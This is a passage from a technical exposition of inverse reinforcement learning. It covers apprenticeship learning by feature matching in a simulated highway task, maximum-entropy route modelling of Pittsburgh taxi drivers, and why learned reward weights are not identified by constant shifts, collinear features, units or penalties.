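Slack works less well when the demonstrator's choices are divided. If the demonstrator follows A, B and C equally often, the program returns w = 0 whatever the penalty on slack, because the constraints rule out zero only when they have no slack. Slack also discards information. The program returns the same weights, (1, 1), whether the demonstrator chooses A one day in ten or one day in twenty, although for a soft-optimal expert these frequencies would show how close A's reward is to B's.

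Probabilistic methods do slightly better than the margin method in tests on real routes. In Ziebart and colleagues' comparison on taxi trips, the margin method's predicted routes matched the real ones for 75.3% of the distance, against 78.8% for their own method. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) compares a variant of the margin method with Bayesian and maximum-entropy methods in nine metropolitan areas. With a linear reward, the margin method predicted a driver's entire route correctly 42.4% of the time, and the other two each did so 45.2% of the time. The hand-tuned penalties that all three methods started from did so 42.7% of the time.

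With a separate weight for every road segment, the margin method rose to 48.5%, close to the other methods' 49.0% and 49.2%. Missing features, rather than drivers' mistakes, may therefore explain part of its poorer performance with linear rewards. For mopeds and scooters, its gap with the Bayesian method narrowed less, from about 2.5 percentage points to 1.4.

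## Simulated highway driving: matching features without knowing weights

A learner that only has to perform as well as the expert doesn't need a margin or a prior to pick one weight vector out of the many that fit. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, taught a simulated car to drive by searching for a policy with the same feature expectations as a human driver. They proved that such a policy gets the same expected reward as the driver, whatever the driver's weights are.

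### Two minutes of driving in five styles

The car travels at 25 metres per second on a three-lane highway, faster than all the other cars. It has five actions, of which three steer it into one of the lanes and two steer it off the road to the left or right, where it drives parallel to the highway. Because its speed is fixed, leaving the road is sometimes the only way to avoid a crash.

The state has 15 features. Five record whether the car is off-road left, in the left, middle or right lane, or off-road right. The other ten record the distance to the closest car in the same lane, in whole car lengths from −7 to +2, where zero is a collision.

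One of the two researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, which gave 1,200 samples per style. The "nice" driver avoids collisions above all, prefers lanes further to the right, and ranks off-road driving below any lane. The "nasty" driver hits as many cars as possible. The third driver keeps to the right lane but leaves the road to avoid cars, and the fourth drives off-road on the right and returns to the road to hit cars. The fifth stays in the middle lane and ignores all other cars.

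The algorithm ran for 30 iterations on each style, and Abbeel and Ng then chose one of the resulting policies by inspection. They report that the car reproduced the style every time. They could not score the policies by reward because no one had specified a true reward for these styles, but the feature expectations give a rough measure of the fit. The nasty driver was in collision 11.7% of the time and its copy 13.3%, while the nice driver never hit anyone and its copy was in collision 0.01% of the time. Lane use matched less closely, as the nasty driver spent 47% of the time in the middle lane and its copy 32%.

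### The projection algorithm

Write μ_E for the expert's feature expectations. The simpler of the paper's two algorithms works as follows.

1. Estimate μ_E by averaging the discounted feature totals of the demonstrations.
2. Pick any policy, compute its feature expectations and call them μ̄.
3. Set w = μ_E − μ̄. If the length of w is at most ε, stop.
4. Use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for the reward w·φ, and compute its feature expectations μ.
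5. Move μ̄ to the point closest to μ_E on the line through μ̄ and μ. Return to step 3.

If some policy can attain μ_E, the new μ̄ always lies between the old one and μ, so some mixed policy attains it. A mixed policy picks one of the policies found so far at random, with fixed probabilities, and follows it for the whole run. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, show how to turn any mixed policy into an ordinary policy that chooses actions at random in each state and has the same value.

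In the three-policy example, A, B and C have feature expectations (3,0), (2,2) and (0,3), and the expert follows B. The algorithm starts from A, so the first weights are (2,2) − (3,0) = (−1,2). The best policy for these weights is C, which scores 6. On the line from A to C, the point closest to (2,2) is the midpoint (1.5,1.5), so the next weights are (0.5,0.5). B scores highest under these weights, so μ̄ moves to (2,2) and the algorithm stops.

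The first weights contradict the demonstration, since only positive weights make B the best policy. They correct the current policy, which has too much of feature 1, so that feature gets a negative weight whether or not the expert values it. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) shows that the algorithm is an instance of the Frank-Wolfe method, a general way to minimize a convex function over a polytope. Here the function is half the squared distance to μ_E, and w is the direction in which it falls fastest. A feature the expert cares strongly about can still get a weight near zero if the mixture already has the right amount of it.

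The expert does not have to be optimal either. The algorithm can imitate the demonstrator who follows A, B and C equally often, although only zero weights fit that behaviour. Starting from A, it finds C and moves to the midpoint as before, then finds B and moves a third of the way towards it. The resulting mixture follows each policy with probability 1/3, as the demonstrator does.

The second algorithm replaces step 3 with a margin problem: finding the w of length at most one under which the expert beats every policy found so far by as much as possible. On a 128 by 128 grid with 64 features, the two algorithms converged at similar speeds, with the projection algorithm slightly ahead.

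Both versions use only the features of the states the expert visits, not the expert's actions. Moulin, Neu and Viano study this setting in *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025). Their example is learning to drive from a video that shows how a car moves but not what the driver does.

### Why the true weights do not matter

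Suppose the learner has found a policy π with ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε. For any weights w, the difference in value between the two policies is

|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| = |w·(μ(π) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ‖w‖ε

The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Abbeel and Ng assume that every feature lies between 0 and 1 and that ‖w‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the weights, is at most 1, which keeps rewards between −1 and 1. The ordinary length ‖w‖ is never greater than ‖w‖₁, so the difference in value is at most ε.

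The argument holds for all such weights at once, including the true w, so the learner doesn't need to know w. It also doesn't have to reproduce the expert's trajectories. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour point out that when the test reward is in the linear class, one can bound the difference in value directly, even if no policy in the learner's class produces the expert's distribution of trajectories.

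Many policies usually match the same feature expectations, and the guarantee applies equally to all of them. Maximum-entropy IRL selects the most random one.

Two theorems say how much work and data are sufficient. With d features, both algorithms stop after a number of iterations of order

d / ((1−γ)²ε²) · log( d / ((1−γ)ε) )

If the learner has to estimate μ_E from N demonstrations, it comes within ε of the expert with probability at least 1 − δ when

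N ≥ 2d / ((1−γ)²ε²) · log(2d/δ)

For an error of 0.1 in the average reward per step, (1−γ)ε is 0.1. With 15 features, the formula in the proof then gives a limit of about 11,000 iterations, and a 95% guarantee requires about 19,000 demonstrations. The theorems cover the worst case, so they do not explain why the driving experiment worked with 30 iterations and one demonstration per style. The grid experiments also needed far less than the theorems require. A few demonstrations brought the learner close to the expert, while a learner that copied the action seen in each state needed many more.

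Later work tightened the bound on iterations. Zahavy and colleagues remove the logarithm. They also add steps that reduce the probability given to early policies that turn out not to help. With these steps, the number of iterations grows only with log(1/ε), at a rate that depends on the shape of the polytope. Syed and colleagues describe an earlier algorithm by Syed and Schapire whose number of iterations grows with the logarithm of the number of features.

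The driving results are for single policies chosen by eye, but the guarantee applies only to the mixed policy. For the nasty style, the copy differs enough from the demonstration that a driver who cared only about being in the middle lane, with a weight of 1 on it, would lose 0.147 in reward per step by switching to the copy.

A policy that is as good as the expert for every w also has the expert's faults. Syed and colleagues avoid this by assuming all weights are positive or zero and sum to one, so the learner can look for a policy that beats the expert on every feature. In a driving simulator that rewarded speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road, they used an expert that drove fast but badly. The learned policy was just as fast and earned 9.83 on average under randomly drawn weights, against the expert's 8.25. This works only if the signs are right. With the nasty driver as its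 expert, a learner using these features would still learn to avoid cars. Adding the negative of every feature removes the need to know the signs, but then no policy can beat the expert on every feature. Any gain on one is a loss on its negative, so the learner can at best match the expert.

### What the published weights mean

For each style, Abbeel and Ng list six of the 15 weights that generated the chosen policy. They note that the weights generally make intuitive sense, though their theory guarantees nothing about them. Their example is the nice style, which has negative weights for collisions and driving off-road.

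The car is always in exactly one of the five positions, so the five position features sum to one. Adding a constant c to all five position weights therefore adds c to the reward at every step. In an endless task, this raises the value of every policy by c/(1−γ) and leaves their ranking unchanged. The driver's behaviour therefore cannot determine c, although the algorithm still returns a specific number for each position weight. The last column below is calculated from the printed weights, and the paper does not report it.

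| Style | Off-road left | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Off-road right | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | −0.0439 | 0.0077 | 0.0078 | 0.0318 | −0.0035 | −0.0001 |
| Nasty | −0.1098 | 0.0092 | 0.0487 | 0.0576 | −0.0056 | 0.0001 |
| Right lane nice | −0.0051 | −0.0573 | −0.0386 | 0.0929 | 0.0081 | 0.0000 |
| Right lane nasty | −0.0001 | −0.0487 | −0.0666 | 0.0590 | 0.0564 | 0.0000 |
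| Middle lane | −0.0108 | −0.2765 | 0.8126 | −0.5099 | −0.0154 | 0.0000 |

In every row the position weights sum to zero, within rounding. This follows from step 3 of the algorithm. For any policy, the five position entries of μ add up to 1/(1−γ), because the car is in exactly one of the five positions at each step. Mixing policies doesn't change that total, so μ_E and μ̄ have the same total, and the position entries of w = μ_E − μ̄ sum to zero. The margin version gives the same result, because its w points from the nearest mixture to μ_E. Rescaling w leaves the sum at zero.

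The five weights sum to zero, so they cannot all be positive, even for a driver who enjoyed all five positions. The minus sign on off-road right in the nice style therefore comes from the algorithm. Adding 0.0439 to all five weights brings off-road left to zero and off-road right to +0.0404, and the predicted driving stays the same. Of all the shifted versions, the one that sums to zero has the shortest weight vector, so a penalty on squared length would choose it too.

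The shift does not affect differences between positions. In the nice style, the right lane is worth 0.0353 more per step than off-road right, whatever the constant. In the "right lane nice" style, off-road right is worth 0.0848 less than the right lane and 0.0467 more than the middle lane, which fits a driver who leaves the right lane only to avoid a car and then goes right. The positive weight on off-road right in this style doesn't show that the driver likes leaving the road.

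Even differences between the lane weights need careful interpretation. The "right lane nasty" driver spent 71% of the time off-road on the right and 29% in the right lane, yet the right lane has a slightly higher weight than the off-road area. The nine unpublished weights on distances to other cars presumably offset this difference. The collision weight may also be arbitrary. If exactly one of the ten distance features is active at every moment, these features also sum to one, and the same constant can be added to all their weights. The paper does not say what the features record when no car is in range.

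### When a constant changes behaviour

Adding a constant c to the reward at every step leaves the ranking of policies unchanged only in endless tasks and tasks of fixed length. A run of T steps gains c(1 + γ + … + γᵀ⁻¹), so if the agent can influence when the task ends, a positive c increases the return of longer runs more than that of shorter ones.

Suppose the highway had an exit that ended the drive, with no reward afterwards. If we ignore other cars, a driver with the published "nice" weights receives a reward of 0.0318 for every step in the right lane and so never takes the exit. Subtracting 0.04 from all five position weights keeps the order of the lanes, but each step in the right lane now gives a reward of -0.0082, so the driver takes the exit at the first opportunity.

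A demonstration on that highway would contain information about the constant. The position entries of μ would add up to the discounted length of the drive. The position entries of w would no longer have to sum to zero, and would instead add up to the difference in that length between the expert's drives and the mixture's. The danger comes from transferring weights learned in an endless task to one that can end, or from shifting rewards for convenience in a task that can end.

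*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small tests for imitation and reward learning programs, includes a test that isolates the effect. The agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in one version and −1 in the other, so the constant alone determines whether the agent should stay or leave. Many programs wrongly assign a value of zero to end states. If such a program's learned rewards are all negative, its agent learns to end the episode early, which looks like success on any task where stopping early is right. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) describes the same two biases in learners that train a classifier to tell the expert's behaviour from their own and use its output as a reward.

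One remedy is to learn a reward for the end state too, as in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov et al., 2018). Another is to correct the reward on the last step. *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems* (De Asis, Elsayed and He, 2026) treats an ended episode as an endless loop with zero reward. If b is subtracted at every step, it should also be subtracted at every step of the loop, which adds up to b/(1−γ) on the step that ends the episode. With b = 0.04 and γ = 0.99, every policy then loses exactly 4 in total, no matter when its episode ends. This correction is a case of potential-based shaping.

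Adding a constant to every reward can make the best policy harder to find, even when it doesn't change which policy is best. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) cites experiments on two small endless tasks in which a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm performed poorly when all rewards included the same constant.

### Where the guarantee stops

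The guarantee assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the features. If the reward also contains a term that the features cannot express, of size at most e at each step, this term can change the value of each policy by up to e/(1−γ). The gap between learner and expert can then grow from ε to ε + 2e/(1−γ). Abbeel and Ng call this a graceful degradation, and the added loss is proportional to e, but the factor is 200 when γ = 0.99. They mention in their introduction that drivers may not want to change lanes too often, yet none of the 15 features counts lane changes, so a car that repeatedly switches between two lanes can match the features of a car that changes lanes once.

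The start distribution must also stay the same, since feature expectations are averages over starting states. Suppose runs begin equally often in two places. The expert collects (2,0) from the first and (0,2) from the second, and the learner does the reverse. Both average (1,1), so they have equal value for every w. If all runs begin in the first place, the expert's value is 2w₁ and the learner's is 2w₂.

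Finally, the transition probabilities must not change. Suppose a car comes up behind a slower one and can either hit it or swerve onto the grass for two steps. If the features count steps off-road and collisions, without discounting, swerving gives (2,0) and staying in lane gives (0,1). Weights of (−1,−3) and (−1,−10) both favour swerving, which scores −2 under either, while staying scores −3 under the first and −10 under the second. A learner that swerves matches the expert exactly under both sets of weights.

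Then rain turns the grass to mud, and a car that swerves needs five steps to get back. Swerving now gives (5,0). Under the weights (−1,−3), swerving scores −5 and hitting the other car scores −3, so hitting it is better. Under (−1,−10), swerving still scores −5 but hitting the car scores −10, so swerving is better. The learner cannot determine from the old demonstration which of the two the expert would do.

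In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) showed how large the loss can be. They generated random problems with 20 states and 5 actions, learned linear rewards from 100 demonstrations by a soft-optimal expert, and tested the rewards under 1,000 new sets of transition probabilities. In one series of tests, rewards learned under a single set of probabilities lost 0.18 in the worst case, more than the 0.15 lost by copying the expert's policy. Spreading the same number of demonstrations evenly over ten sets of probabilities cut the loss to about 0.03. The features only labelled states and actions, so the linear assumption removed less ambiguity than it would have with a few well-chosen features.

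## Taxi routes in Pittsburgh: exactly collinear features

Matching an expert's feature expectations does not determine which of the many matching policies to follow or which weights to attribute to the expert. Ziebart and colleagues chose the most random behaviour that still matches, and used this rule to learn taxi drivers' route preferences. The rule also produces weights, but with the features they used, many different weights fit equally well.

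### Twenty-five drivers and 13,000 trips

Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS traces from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. They fitted the traces to a road map and split them into about 13,000 trips wherever a taxi stopped for long enough. After discarding roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too cyclic or too noisy, they trained their model on a fifth of the rest and tested it on the other 7,403.

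The road network is a Markov decision process with over 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 moves between segments as actions. A move always leads to the same segment, and a trip ends at its destination. Destinations differ between trips, but all trips share one set of weights, so every trip helps to determine them.

A route has 22 features. They record how many miles it covers on each type of road, in each speed class and on roads with each number of lanes, and how often it goes straight, left, right, hard left or hard right at a junction. The cost of a route is a weighted sum of these features.

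| Method | Distance matched | Routes at least 90% matched | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action-based, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The first method predicts the fastest route from the speed of each road and learns nothing. Learning weights by maximum entropy raised the share of distance matched by about six percentage points. The gap of 1.06 in log probability means that the maximum-entropy model typically gave a driver's actual route almost three times the probability that the action-based model did. It is unclear whether the log-probability column covers the training routes or the withheld ones, because Ziebart and colleagues refer to the former in their text and the latter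 in the caption.

The action-based model, from Bayesian IRL, assigns probabilities to single moves rather than to whole routes. Suppose three routes are equally good, but two begin with the same move. The action-based model gives those two 25% each and the other 50%, while the maximum-entropy model gives each route one third.

### From matched features to path probabilities

Take trips between one pair of endpoints. Let f(p) be the feature totals of path p, and f̃ their average over the demonstrated trips. The task is to find the probabilities P(p) that maximize the entropy −Σ P(p) log P(p), subject to Σ P(p) = 1 and Σ P(p) f(p) = f̃. With a multiplier ν for the first constraint and a vector of multipliers w for the second, setting the derivative with respect to P(p) to zero gives

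−log P(p) − 1 + ν + w·f(p) = 0

The solution is

P(p) = exp(w·f(p)) / Z(w), where Z(w) = Σ_q exp(w·f(q))

The multipliers now serve as reward weights. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) derives a more general model that maximizes the randomness of the agent's actions given the states it reaches, and shows that the model reduces to this formula when the moves and the starting state are deterministic.

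The drivers in this model are therefore soft-optimal experts, with λ = 1 and no discounting. Each move has probability exp(Q − V), where Q includes the V of the next segment. Multiplying these probabilities along a path cancels the intermediate V terms, so the path has probability exp(total reward − V(start)). Transport researchers call this model recursive logit, according to *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*. It requires Z to be finite, so driving in circles must reduce the total reward enough. Ziebart and colleagues limited this problem by considering only a fixed class of reasonably good paths.

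The log-likelihood of the demonstrations, per trip, is w·f̃ − log Z(w), and its gradient is

f̃ − Σ_p P(p) f(p)

The gradient is the difference between the drivers' feature counts and those the model predicts. If the model predicts too many highway miles, training lowers the reward weight on highway miles. At the maximum the two sets of counts match, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies.

There are too many paths to list, so the algorithm computes the expected counts in two passes. It first works backwards from the destination, adding up the exponentiated rewards of all paths from each segment to the end. These sums give the probability of each move. It then works forwards from the start, using these probabilities to compute the expected number of times a driver uses each segment under the model.

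### Which changes the routes cannot reveal

Differentiating the log-likelihood a second time gives minus the covariance matrix of the path features under the model. For a change of weights in direction v, the curvature is

−Var(v·f)

The variance of v·f is never negative, so every local maximum of the log-likelihood is a global maximum, but the log-likelihood can still be flat in some directions. Every path has positive probability, so the variance is zero only if v·f is the same for all paths between the endpoints. Adding v to w then multiplies every exp(w·f(p)) by the same factor, which cancels against Z. If v·f differs between two paths, adding v changes the ratio of their probabilities, so a direction v is unidentified exactly when v·f is the same for all paths between the same endpoints. With many trips, this must hold for every pair of endpoints, but the common value can differ from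 pair to pair.

The condition on endpoints matters because a feature such as metres climbed minus metres descended has the same total on every route between two given places, so no number of trips would reveal its weight. Leaving paths out of the model can only add unidentified directions, because fewer paths remain on which v·f could differ. This form of the test assumes deterministic moves, but Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a version that also covers random ones.

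In an early extended abstract, Ziebart and colleagues write that their method removes the ambiguity about reward functions, though they allow that the exact reward may be unrecoverable. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, call the method's parameter choices "well-defined". The distribution over paths is well-defined, because entropy is strictly concave and so only one matching distribution can maximize it. But the weights are well-defined only if no direction v passes the test above, and several do with the taxi features.

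### Three counts of the same miles

*Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), a companion paper by the same team using the same drivers, gives an example of a driver's feature counts, with slightly different categories.

| Group | Miles in each category | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Road type | highway 3.3, major street 2.0, local street 0.3 | 5.6 |
| Speed class | above 55 mph 4.0, 35–54 mph 1.1, 25–34 mph 0.5, slower 0 | 5.6 |
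| Lanes | three or more 0.5, two 3.3, one 1.8 | 5.6 |

The sums agree because each road segment has one type, one speed class and one number of lanes, so all three groups count the same miles. If the weight of every road type rises by 10 seconds per mile and the weight of every speed class falls by 10 seconds per mile, the road types in the example add 56 seconds and the speed classes subtract 56. The changes also cancel on every other route, so no route's total changes. The same shift works between road types and lanes, so the weights are unidentified in two independent directions. Neither paper mentions this, but it follows from their description of the features, provided that every segment has exactly one category in each group.

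A third direction involves the turns. Besides the 22 features, Ziebart and colleagues learned a fixed cost of 1.4 seconds for each road segment, which penalizes routes made up of many short roads. A route with n segments has n − 1 junctions, and at each one the driver either goes straight or turns. If we add one second to the cost of going straight and of every kind of turn, and subtract one second from the segment cost, a route's cost changes by (n − 1) − n = −1 second. This change is the same for routes of any length, so the probabilities stay the same. The routes can therefore determine at most 20 independent combinations of the 23 weights.

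These shifts would not change any column of the results table. The margin method and the action-based model also depend only on cost differences between routes with the same endpoints, so better predictions are not evidence that a method has found the right level for a group of weights.

The companion paper adds more features, which creates more collinearity. To model rush hours, Ziebart and colleagues added copies of the features, each active in only one of five periods of the day. Interstate miles in the five periods add up to total interstate miles, so cost can shift between the general interstate weight and its five copies without changing any route's total. A positive cost on rush-hour interstate miles therefore doesn't show on its own that drivers avoid the interstate at rush hour. The paper also gives every road segment its own feature, and the weights on these features alone could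 reproduce the cost of any combination of road type, speed and lanes. Adding information on time of day, day of week and traffic still raised the share of next turns predicted correctly from 91.0% to 93.2%.

In the 23-weight model, none of these shifts changes the differences between weights in the same group. If a mile of local road costs 0.3 more than a mile of highway because of its type, it still does after both weights rise by 0.1. The model can therefore predict the effect of raising a street's speed limit, which depends on the difference between two speed classes. The total cost of a mile with a given type, speed and number of lanes also stays the same. The shifts do change the level of a group and the ratios between its weights, so the data don't support a statement like "local roads cost two and a half times as much as highways" about the road-type weights alone.

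Ratios of weights can be meaningful. Transport researchers often divide a time weight by a money weight to get the value of time. According to *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, this requires a convention for the scale and no unobserved influences related to time or cost. It also requires that no change in either weight can be offset by changing the weights of other features.

### Costs in seconds

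Ziebart and colleagues plot the learned costs in seconds, with interstate driving fixed at 65 miles per hour. A mile takes 55.4 seconds at that speed, so they multiply all the weights by the number that makes a mile of interstate cost 55.4 seconds. This scaling sets the chart's unit but not the level of any group.

The caption does not specify whether the cost of a mile of interstate is the road-type weight for interstates alone or the total after adding the weights for speed and lanes. The choice affects every number in the chart. The following invented weights, with lanes left out for simplicity, show how much. The second column moves 0.1 per mile from the speed classes to the road types. In both columns, the cost of a left turn is 0.15 higher than the cost of going straight.

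| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Interstate, type weight | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Local road, type weight | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Fast road, speed weight | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Slow road, speed weight | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Whole cost of a fast interstate mile | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Whole cost of a slow local mile | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Extra cost of a left turn, if the type weight is 55.4 seconds | 41.5 s | 27.7 s |
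| Extra cost of a left turn, if the whole mile is 55.4 seconds | 15.1 s | 15.1 s |

Both columns predict the same routes. If the conversion to seconds uses only the type weight, a left turn equals 41.5 seconds in one column and 27.7 in the other, although the turn weights are the same. With this conversion, even differences within a group lose their meaning when expressed in seconds. If the conversion uses the sum of all the weights that apply to the mile, a left turn equals 15.1 seconds in both columns.

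The companion paper's chart has separate curves for road type and speed, with costs in seconds that assume driving at 65 miles per hour "on fastest and largest roads". This wording suggests that the conversion is based on a particular kind of road rather than on a single weight, but Ziebart and colleagues do not explain whether the costs on those roads add up to 55.4 seconds with the two curves alone or with the lane weight included. In any case, the height of each curve is arbitrary, and only the rise from one end of a curve to the other can carry information about the drivers.

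The 1.4 seconds per segment is also undetermined, because it depends on the conversion and because it can be shifted into the turn costs. If the model gives going straight a cost of zero, 1.4 seconds is the combined cost of driving one more segment and crossing one more junction without turning. If going straight has its own weight, only the sum of that weight and the per-segment cost is meaningful.

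Expressing the weights in seconds is also an interpretation. Fixing the interstate at 55.4 seconds a mile assumes that drivers care only about travel time there, but they may also like or dislike interstates because of stress or the risk of delays. If two drivers would accept the same delay to avoid a left turn, but only one finds interstates pleasant, that driver will appear to dislike left turns more in seconds than the other.

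### How training chose a level

Training returned one set of weights, so something in the procedure must have set their level. Ziebart and colleagues cite a result by Dudík and Schapire that if the feature averages are known only to within some error, the maximum-entropy problem gains a penalty on the absolute values of the weights. Ziebart and colleagues used exponentiated gradient, an algorithm they describe as having a similar effect, instead of adding the penalty explicitly.

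With the categories in the table of miles, an absolute-value penalty favors putting cost on road types over speed classes, because there are three road types and four speed classes. Moving one unit of cost per mile from speeds to types lowers four weights and raises three, so the sum of absolute values falls by one. The sum keeps falling until the lowest-cost speed class reaches zero. If the mapmaker had used only two speed classes, the penalty would have moved costs the other way. Road types and lanes have three categories each, so moving cost between them leaves the penalty unchanged as long as all the costs stay positive. The level of each group therefore depends on how finely someone divided the categories, which is unrelated to the taxi drivers' behavior.

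Exponentiated gradient behaves similarly but also depends on its starting point. The version Ziebart and colleagues published starts from random weights, and each step multiplies a weight by the exponential of a small number times its component of the gradient. The road-type components add up to the error in total miles, as do the speed-class components. Each step therefore multiplies the product of the road-type weights and the product of the speed weights by the same factor, so the ratio of the two products never changes. If all the weights start at 0.1, the products are 0.001 and 0.0001, and the ratio stays at 10 throughout training. If they start at 0.01, it stays at 100. The two runs can fit the routes equally well, but their levels differ. As the starting weights get smaller, the ratio grows and at least one speed weight moves towards zero, where the absolute-value penalty would put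 it.

The companion paper also adds a penalty on the squares of the weights to prevent overfitting. If the penalty is equally strong for every weight, the road-type weights, the speed weights and the lane weights end up with the same sum. Ordinary gradient ascent from zero would also make these sums equal without any penalty, for the same reason that the position weights of the simulated highway car summed to zero. The units of the features also change the effect of such penalties on the weights.

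An analyst can set the level explicitly by choosing a reference category in each group. Suppose we remove the features for highways, for speeds above 55 miles per hour and for three or more lanes, and add one for total miles. We need the added feature because without it a mile of fast, wide highway would cost nothing beyond the segment cost. The weight on total miles is then the cost of a mile of fast, wide highway, and each remaining weight is the extra cost of a mile that differs from it in one respect. Similarly, removing the feature for going straight makes going straight the reference for the turns. Without a penalty, the model can express exactly the same preferences as before, and fixing the weight on total miles at 55.4 seconds gives the conversion a clear meaning. Adding a penalty can make predictions depend on the choice of reference, because the penalty pulls the cost of every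 other kind of road towards that of the reference.

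## Distance or travel time: how units and penalties choose weights

Suppose an observer wants to know how much drivers dislike distance and how much they dislike travel time. Every road in the demonstrations has a speed of 60 km/h, so each kilometre takes one minute and the two features are exactly collinear. Let a be the penalty per kilometre and b the penalty per minute. The drivers are soft-optimal with λ = 1. From their choices between shorter and longer routes, the observer can infer that an extra kilometre and the minute it takes carry a total penalty of a + b = 1, but not how that total is split between distance and time.

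With the redundant taxi features, shifting the penalty between groups changed no prediction. Here, distance in kilometres equals time in minutes only at 60 km/h, so the way the penalty is divided between them affects predictions as soon as a driver can take a faster road.

### Three units, two routes

A common way to pick one solution is to take the weights with the smallest sum of squares. If the observer records time in minutes, this means minimizing a² + b² subject to a + b = 1, which gives a = b = 0.5.

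If the observer records time in seconds, let y be the weight on each second. The condition becomes a + 60y = 1. The shortest vector that satisfies a linear equation is proportional to the equation's coefficients, here 1 and 60, so a = 1/3601 and y = 60/3601. A minute then has a weight of 3600/3601, and nearly all the weight falls on time. If the observer records time in hours, the condition is a + z/60 = 1, where z is the weight on each hour. The solution is a = 3600/3601 and z = 60/3601, and nearly all the weight falls on distance.

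Now a driver can choose between 20 km at 120 km/h, which takes 10 minutes, and 12 km at 60 km/h, which takes 12 minutes.

| Unit of time | Cost per km | Cost per minute | Fast route, 20a + 10b | Short route, 12a + 12b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 20.00 | 12.00 |
| Minutes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 15.00 | 12.00 |
| Seconds | 0.0003 | 0.9997 | 10.00 | 12.00 |

All three learners fit the demonstrations perfectly, but the one that used seconds takes the fast route and the other two take the short one. For a soft-optimal driver, the predicted probability of taking the fast route is 5% with minutes and 88% with seconds. The short route costs 12 under every split, while the fast one costs 10 + 10a, so the fast route becomes the better choice when a falls below 0.2, which happens when the unit of time is shorter than 30 seconds.

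The problem remains without the penalty. *When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?* (Amari, Ba and colleagues, 2020) starts from the well-known fact that in linear regression with more features than examples, gradient descent from zero ends at the shortest weight vector that fits. The same happens with these routes because each training step moves the weights in proportion to differences in features between routes. With time in seconds, those differences always have the ratio 1 to 60.

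### The penalty in other coordinates

Changing units is one case of replacing the features φ by φ' = Mφ, where M is an invertible matrix. The new weights w' express the same reward as the old weights w if w'·Mφ = w·φ for every φ, which means w = Mᵀw'. The penalty on the new weights is then

‖w'‖² = wᵀ(MᵀM)⁻¹w

When the unit of time changes from minutes to seconds, M has 1 and 60 on its diagonal, and the penalty becomes a² + b²/3600. This barely penalizes the weight on time, b, so the solution puts the weight there. The shortest weight vector in maximum margin planning depends on units in the same way.

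If M is a rotation, MᵀM is the identity matrix and the squared penalty does not change. In *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, Ng (2004) proves that logistic regression with a squared penalty makes the same predictions after any rotation of the features. A soft-optimal choice between two routes follows a logistic regression on the differences between their features, so the result applies here.

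The weights chosen by a penalty on absolute values depend on rotations of the features as well as on units. If time is measured in hours, the penalty puts all the weight on distance, and if it is measured in seconds, all the weight on time. In minutes, every split in which neither a nor b is negative ties, because |a| + |b| equals 1. Suppose the observer rotates the features by 45 degrees, replacing distance and minutes with their sum and their difference, each divided by √2. The weights become (a + b)/√2 and (b − a)/√2. The rotation adds no information, but the penalty now selects an equal split, because the sum of the new weights' absolute values is smallest when a = b.

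This dependence helps when few features matter. Ng tested both penalties on problems with 100 training examples and up to 1,000 features, of which only one mattered. The error stayed low with the absolute-value penalty however many irrelevant features there were, but with the squared penalty it quickly approached 50%, no better than guessing. Ng also proves that any method unaffected by rotating the features needs, in the worst case, a number of examples that grows at least in proportion to the number of features. A learner can therefore benefit from assuming that few features matter only if it treats the given features differently from combinations of them, and that assumption may be wrong for a list that someone compiled for convenience.

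### Penalties as beliefs about drivers

As with the margin method, a squared penalty is equivalent to a normal prior centred on zero, because the logarithm of that prior's density is −w²/(2σ²) plus a constant. An absolute-value penalty is equivalent to a Laplace prior centred on zero.

Suppose the prior for each weight has a standard deviation of 1. If the observer records time in minutes, a loss of 1 unit of reward per minute is one standard deviation from zero. If time is in seconds, one standard deviation is a loss of 60 per minute, and if it is in hours, only 1/60 per minute. The observer may have meant only to keep the weights small, but choosing seconds instead of hours multiplies the loss per minute assumed to be typical of drivers by 3,600.

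The full posterior also shows how little the demonstrations settled. With a + b = 1, the prior in minutes gives a mean of 0.5 for a, with a standard deviation of 0.71, and a 34% probability that the fast route is better. That probability is 58% with seconds and practically zero with hours, so the choice of unit affects the observer's confidence as well as the best guess.

### Natural gradients and transformed features

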